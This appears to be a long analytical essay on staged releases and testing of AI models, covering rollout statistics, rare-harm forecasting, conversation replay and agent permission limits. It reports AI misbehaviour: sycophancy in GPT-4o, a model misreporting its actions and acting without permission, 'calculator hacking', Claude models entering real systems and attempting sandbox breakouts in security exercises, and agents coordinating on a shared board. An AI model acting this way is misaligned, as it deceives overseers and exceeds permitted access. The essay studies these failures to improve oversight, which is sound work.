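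Automated tests are useful only if they detect the faults that matter. One way to check is to run them on a version known to be broken. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed tests that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably. The choice of tests mattered in the length-limit case, where the first set found nothing and one test in the broader set found a 3% drop.

Expert testers can notice problems that nobody has thought to measure, but their impressions are vague. A company that stopped for every doubt would release very little. A reasonable compromise is to treat a doubt as a reason to write a new test before launch. If OpenAI had spent a few days asking why GPT-4o felt wrong to testers, it might have found a way to measure flattery.

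### What the companies changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looks good. It also added sycophancy tests, planned an opt-in early phase for user feedback, and said it would announce even small updates.

Some evidence suggests that the new rule has an effect. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before it acted. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). By contrast, in April 2025 the company used its tests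 for deception mostly to track progress, not to block launches. But one cancelled release doesn't show that OpenAI would now catch a subtler fault, or one that users enjoy.

xAI's first remedies did not prevent the next failure. In May 2025, it promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks on who could change them, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. Less than eight weeks later, the July update changed Grok's instructions through other software. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the line about political correctness never appeared in the prompts xAI had published. Willison recommends publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use, since the manual process had clearly failed. The monitoring may have worked better. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, though the bot stayed online until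 the update had been live for 16 hours.

After its 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous quality tests on the servers that customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests. Such tests check small pieces of code separately and could have targeted the token-selection step.

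Six months later, Anthropic's tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting. The new faults were in Claude Code, not the servers, so this doesn't prove that the 2025 repairs failed. Cloudflare's 2019 promise was similarly narrow, covering only firewall rules.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of tests, separately for each model, on every change to its system prompt. It also promises bake times and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable, but this depends on engineers recognising such a change in advance. They might not have recognised the change of 26 March as one, because they meant it only to save time and money. Anthropic has not published figures on how many faults the new stages have caught. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who still found Claude Code barely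 usable after the fixes, but one complaint is weak evidence that the fixes failed.

### The case for releasing first and correcting quickly

Releasing updates and then correcting them arguably worked in all of these cases. The companies found and removed each fault, usually within days or weeks, and nobody had to visit machines one by one as CrowdStrike's customers did. OpenAI writes that its tests can't predict every problem and that real use helps to reveal subtle ones. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and longer rollout stages would have delayed the good ones too. For a fault like the length limits, which lowered one test score by 3% for four days, a long wait before every prompt change might do more harm than it prevents.

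The argument is weaker for GPT-4o, because a rollback doesn't undo a decision someone made on bad advice. If OpenAI had kept the update at 1% of users until that Sunday, it would have reached about 5 million weekly users instead of as many as 500 million. OpenAI would have received fewer complaints, but 5 million people would still have produced plenty of conversations and ratings to examine. OpenAI had already shown that it could change the system prompt within hours, so correcting the update for the smaller group would have been easy.

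The record also omits faults that no one identified. Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests for 24 days, and complaints rose sharply only when an unrelated change greatly increased that share. Without that change, the fault might have continued for much longer.

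## What a staged release can and cannot reveal about an AI model

Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and its developer sends 1% of them to a new model version. If the new version causes a serious harm in one conversation in a million, that harm occurs about once a day in the first stage. If monitoring detects only one case in ten, the developer gets a report every ten days on average. By the rule of three, the developer must wait about 30 days for a 95% chance of at least one report, and by then about 30 harms have occurred.

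*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query, to explain why rare failures matter for models with so many users.

### Stage size, monitoring and harm rate

Let N be the number of conversations a day, s the share that goes to the new version, p the harm rate and m the share of harms that monitoring notices. The number of days needed for a 95% chance of a report is about

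3 / (N × s × p × m)

The new version causes N × s × p harms a day, so it causes about 3/m harms in that time, regardless of the stage size or the harm rate.

| Share on the new version | Harm rate | Harms noticed | Time for a 95% chance of a report | Harms by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 30 days | 30 |
| 10% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 3 days | 30 |
| 100% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 7 hours | 30 |
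| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 3 days | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 300 days | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 | 6 days | 6 |

When a release stage includes more users, the first report of harm comes sooner, but more people are harmed each day. Only better monitoring reduces the number of harms that occur before that report.

A small stage limits the harm done while the developer responds to a report. If the developer needs a day to investigate the report and withdraw the new version, that version causes one more case of harm during the day at 1% of traffic, compared with 100 more after a full release.

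These figures are optimistic, because one report may not be enough to stop a rollout. If the developer waits for five reports, it needs about 92 days to have a 95% chance of receiving them. Monitoring also produces false alarms. At a rate of one per 10,000 harmless conversations, the first stage would produce 100 a day, or about 1,000 for every genuine case.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

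A developer can try to estimate the rate of a rare harm before anyone suffers it. The same question can get a harmless answer on most tries and a harmful one on a few, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a harmful answer for each question in a sample. It then uses the ten riskiest questions to forecast the risk of the worst question in a much larger set.

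The forecast relies on a regular pattern in these probabilities. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions gets a harmful answer one time in 1,000, or 10^-3, and the riskiest of 1,000 questions gets one one time in 100, or 10^-2. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from -3 to -2. If this happens with every tenfold increase in the number of questions, the exponent reaches -1.33 for 10,000 questions and -0.89 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 questions would then get a harmful answer about one time in eight, even though no question in the original sample had a probability close to that.

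Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on choices such as whether to seek power or avoid being switched off. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely, but not to choose between a 1% stage and a 5% stage. Low forecasts are the more dangerous mistake, and they made up only 34% of the forecasts for the worst question.

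The method assumes that future questions will resemble the sample, but real users find new uses for a model and attackers change their approach. The tests also used AI-generated questions and Claude models from 2024, and extrapolated by a factor of at most about 1,000. Going from 90,000 questions to 100 million conversations would require extrapolating by another factor of about 1,000.

Most of the tests calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes a great many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce that number by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for how much less likely the original is to write each answer. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The original's harm rate is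 then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Angell and colleagues also found that wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Rephrasing one question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance for Microsoft's Phi-4 model from about one in a million to 19%. A harm can therefore look extremely rare in a canary until users phrase a request differently. The method requires the model's weights, which a developer has but most outsiders don't. The researchers tested it only on small open models and single questions.

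*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a stepwise search for prompts that produce increasingly extreme behaviour, such as endless answers. The method tracks how unusual each step is and needs no access to the model's weights. The researchers calculate probabilities for artificially generated prompts, and warn that these probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

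### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a way to test a new model on real traffic before release. The team takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next answer. Another model then checks the answers for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After the release, the team repeats the measurement on new traffic to see whether the forecast was right.

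The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. It compared replay with a set of deliberately difficult prompts on the kinds of behaviour that both methods measured. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, replay's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates barely changed.

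The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the real one, which they may be able to remove. They also found that replay would have revealed the behaviour before it first appeared in GPT-5.1, which is encouraging, though it is only one case.

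Replay harms nobody, so a developer can run it for longer than a risky first stage. But the study was designed to find new kinds of bad behaviour that occur at least three times in 100,000 conversations, and the harm in the opening example is 30 times rarer. If the checking model also detected only one case in ten, replaying 1.3 million conversations would have a 12% chance of revealing that harm, and a 95% chance would require replaying 30 million.

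Outsiders can rarely repeat such a test because, as OpenAI notes, companies usually can't share private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried forecasting from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data. This is useful to outside researchers, although it may not apply to other companies' models.

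### Behaviour that waits for a shared condition

If a harm occurs only under a particular condition, the chance of detecting it during a staged rollout can't exceed the probability that the condition occurs during the rollout. Replaying last month's conversations through the new model has the same limit, since they include only the conditions that occurred that month.

A news event can be such a condition. Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told a journalist at Wired that it had not happened. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Wired explained that a model's training data ends on a certain date. The products can search the web, but they don't always do so. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Perplexity also got the story wrong, while Claude and Google's model got it right. Models from different companies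 often share errors, but here switching to Claude or Google's model would have helped. No canary could have included the question before the event, and afterwards many people asked it at once.

A new tool can expose a weakness in a model that has not changed. Suppose a model sometimes misreads which of two customers a message is about. While the model can only draft replies, an employee corrects the name. If the company connects the model to its payment system, the same mistake sends money to the wrong person. This is another example of the mixed case, since the payment system may work perfectly. Williams and colleagues list new tools and world events among the changes that can make their forecasts unreliable.

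On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, affecting many of Waymo's driverless taxis at once. Waymo (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and waiting cars added to the congestion. IoT Insider reports that the confirmation procedures dated from Waymo's early deployment phase. When the fleet is small and lights fail one at a time, a few people can answer every request, so the procedure would have looked safe at an early stage.

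### One mistaken premise in repeated runs

A model can also start from a false premise about its surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left a connection open.

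One of the incidents consisted of four separate runs of the same exercise with Claude Opus 4.7. In all four, the model mistook the same real company for the exercise's fictional target, which had a nearly identical name. Anthropic found no coordination between copies in any of the incidents. The same weights, instructions and misleading circumstances were enough to produce the same mistake. Four runs are too few to establish a rate, but they show why an operator shouldn't assume that copies of a model will make mistakes independently.

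In another incident, an internal research model weighed evidence about whether it had reached the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed that part of the run, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. The date can also mislead a model. In one of Anthropic's simulated exercises, a model assumed the year was still 2025 and took a date in 2026 as a sign that the internet was fake. That kind of assumption becomes less accurate the longer a model stays in use, so the first weeks after release are a poor time to look for the problem.

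Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how serious the problem was. None included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Anthropic later built a simulation of such an exercise, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The rates in ordinary use are probably much lower, since the test was designed to provoke such actions. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise.

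A model that fails often under a rare condition can look harmless in a staged rollout. Suppose a model fails 80% of the time when it sees a certain kind of misleading evidence, which normally appears in one conversation in ten million. If the first stage handles a million conversations a day, the failure occurs about once every 12 days, and monitoring that detects one failure in ten will detect one about every four months. Now suppose that, after the full release, the model handles 100 million conversations a day and a popular tool starts to produce the misleading evidence in one conversation in 1,000. The evidence then appears in 100,000 conversations a day, and the model fails in 80,000 of them.

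Copies of a model can also influence one another, which a trial of isolated agents can't reveal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated through a shared message board.

### How much confidence a clean rollout deserves

There are still two strong arguments for staging. Real users ask for things that nobody thought to test, and a model may act differently when its input looks like a test, so ordinary use provides better evidence than testing does. The success of replay supports this, since a plain sample of real conversations predicted changes better than prompts chosen for their difficulty.

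A staged release also reduces early harm, especially from fairly common faults. If a fault causes harm in one conversation in 10,000, a 1% stage has a 95% chance of producing a report within about seven hours, after 30 harms. If the developer takes another day to respond, there will be about 100 more harms, compared with 10,000 in a day after a full release.

The argument against staging is that a clean result can make people too confident. Suppose the 1% stage runs for a week without a report, and monitoring detects one harm in ten. By the rule of three, the harm rate is probably below one in 233,000, which could still mean about 430 harms a day at full scale. That bound applies only to the conditions of that week.

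People in an early stage may prefer the worse version, as users did with GPT-4o. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training on respecting limits and one without. The version without it did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now believes leaving out the training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

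Both cases are reasons to report a rollout's result as a limit, such as "fewer than one harm in 233,000 conversations under that week's conditions", instead of calling the model safe. They don't justify releasing a model to everyone at once, which would give the developer the same blind spots and less time to react.

### Running versions side by side

An AI developer, like some other software companies, can run a new version on copies of real requests without showing users its answers. *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (2025) notes that operators often run new machine-learning models alongside the existing one in this way. In tests of ordinary software, *FIRE* sends the same recorded requests to the old and new versions, so an unusually heavy request affects both and doesn't distort the comparison.

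Williams and colleagues give a good reason to do the same with chatbots. They found that the rate of bad behaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next, though edits to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. Comparing this month's new model with last month's old one can therefore suggest an improvement that isn't real.

Agents are harder to compare, because the hidden version must not send real emails or delete real files. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding work. When the imitating model had access to the original code and past tool replies, a model asked to pick out the real record chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

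*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes the simpler method of giving the new model the recorded tool results from about 50 past cases and checking whether it reaches the same conclusions. If the new model makes a tool request that the old one never made, there is no recorded result to give it. A comparison also can't reveal a fault that both models share.

### Testing named scenarios

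As with other software, a developer can create a trigger in a test, for example by setting the date a year ahead, adding a surprising news report, connecting a new tool, or giving the model conflicting evidence about whether a system is real.

There is some evidence that this works. Anthropic's standard tests before release now include three scenarios based on the 2026 incidents, and they reveal large differences between models. When a task was impossible without breaking out of a restricted environment, Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. But because Anthropic wrote these scenarios after the incidents, they protect well against a repeat and much less well against a condition that nobody has imagined.

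### Keeping the previous version ready

Rolling back to the old weights has worked for failures introduced by an update, such as GPT-4o's flattery. For a fault that appears only under certain conditions, the older version may be no better, or even worse. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, rolling back from Mythos 5 to the older Opus 4.7 would have cut the rate of severely harmful actions from 82% to 22%, but rolling back from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5 would have raised it from 33% to 82%. The developer should also test the fallback version on each scenario before an emergency.

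### Widening permissions in stages

Developers usually stage a rollout by adding users, but they can also stage it by adding permissions. An office agent might at first only read messages and draft replies. Later it could send replies that a person has approved, then send replies without approval, and finally make payments up to a fixed limit. Each new permission would start again with 1% of users, because a month of harmless drafts is only weak evidence that the agent will handle payments safely.

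This is a proposal, though Anthropic has tested something close to it. Claude Code has an automatic check that can block an agent's action before it runs. Anthropic estimated that it would have blocked 66% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55% in the Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7% in the incident with the internal research model, possibly because that run looked like a normal exercise. These figures measure the blocking of individual actions, so they don't show whether widening permissions gradually would reveal problems earlier.

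The incidents suggest that the limits should not depend on a judgment about each action. Written instructions are also unreliable. A reminder of the permitted limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. But an agent with no connection to the payment system can't make a payment, whatever it concludes about its situation. The developer also has to check that each limit works. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

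Human approval also has a limit, as Waymo found. If every copy of a model sends approval requests at the same time, people either fall behind or start approving them without reading them.

### Limiting what all copies can do together

Even if each copy of an agent has a low limit, the fleet's total can be large. Suppose a company uses 100,000 copies to handle complaints. Each may give ten refunds of $50 a day, but together they normally give 10,000 a day. If a news event or a misleading message leads every copy to use its full allowance, the company pays out $50 million in a day. A limit of 20,000 refunds a day for the whole fleet would reduce that to $1 million.

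This is also a proposal, but the Waymo outage is a good argument for it. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. Clearing them in the right order may be difficult if the operator treats each car as independent instead of as part of a system. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo eventually acted on the whole fleet, telling the cars to pull over and returning them to their depots in waves.

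A fleet-wide limit can also stop legitimate work. If an airline used such agents and a storm cancelled hundreds of flights, far more passengers than usual would be owed refunds on the same day, and they would have to wait until someone raised the limit.
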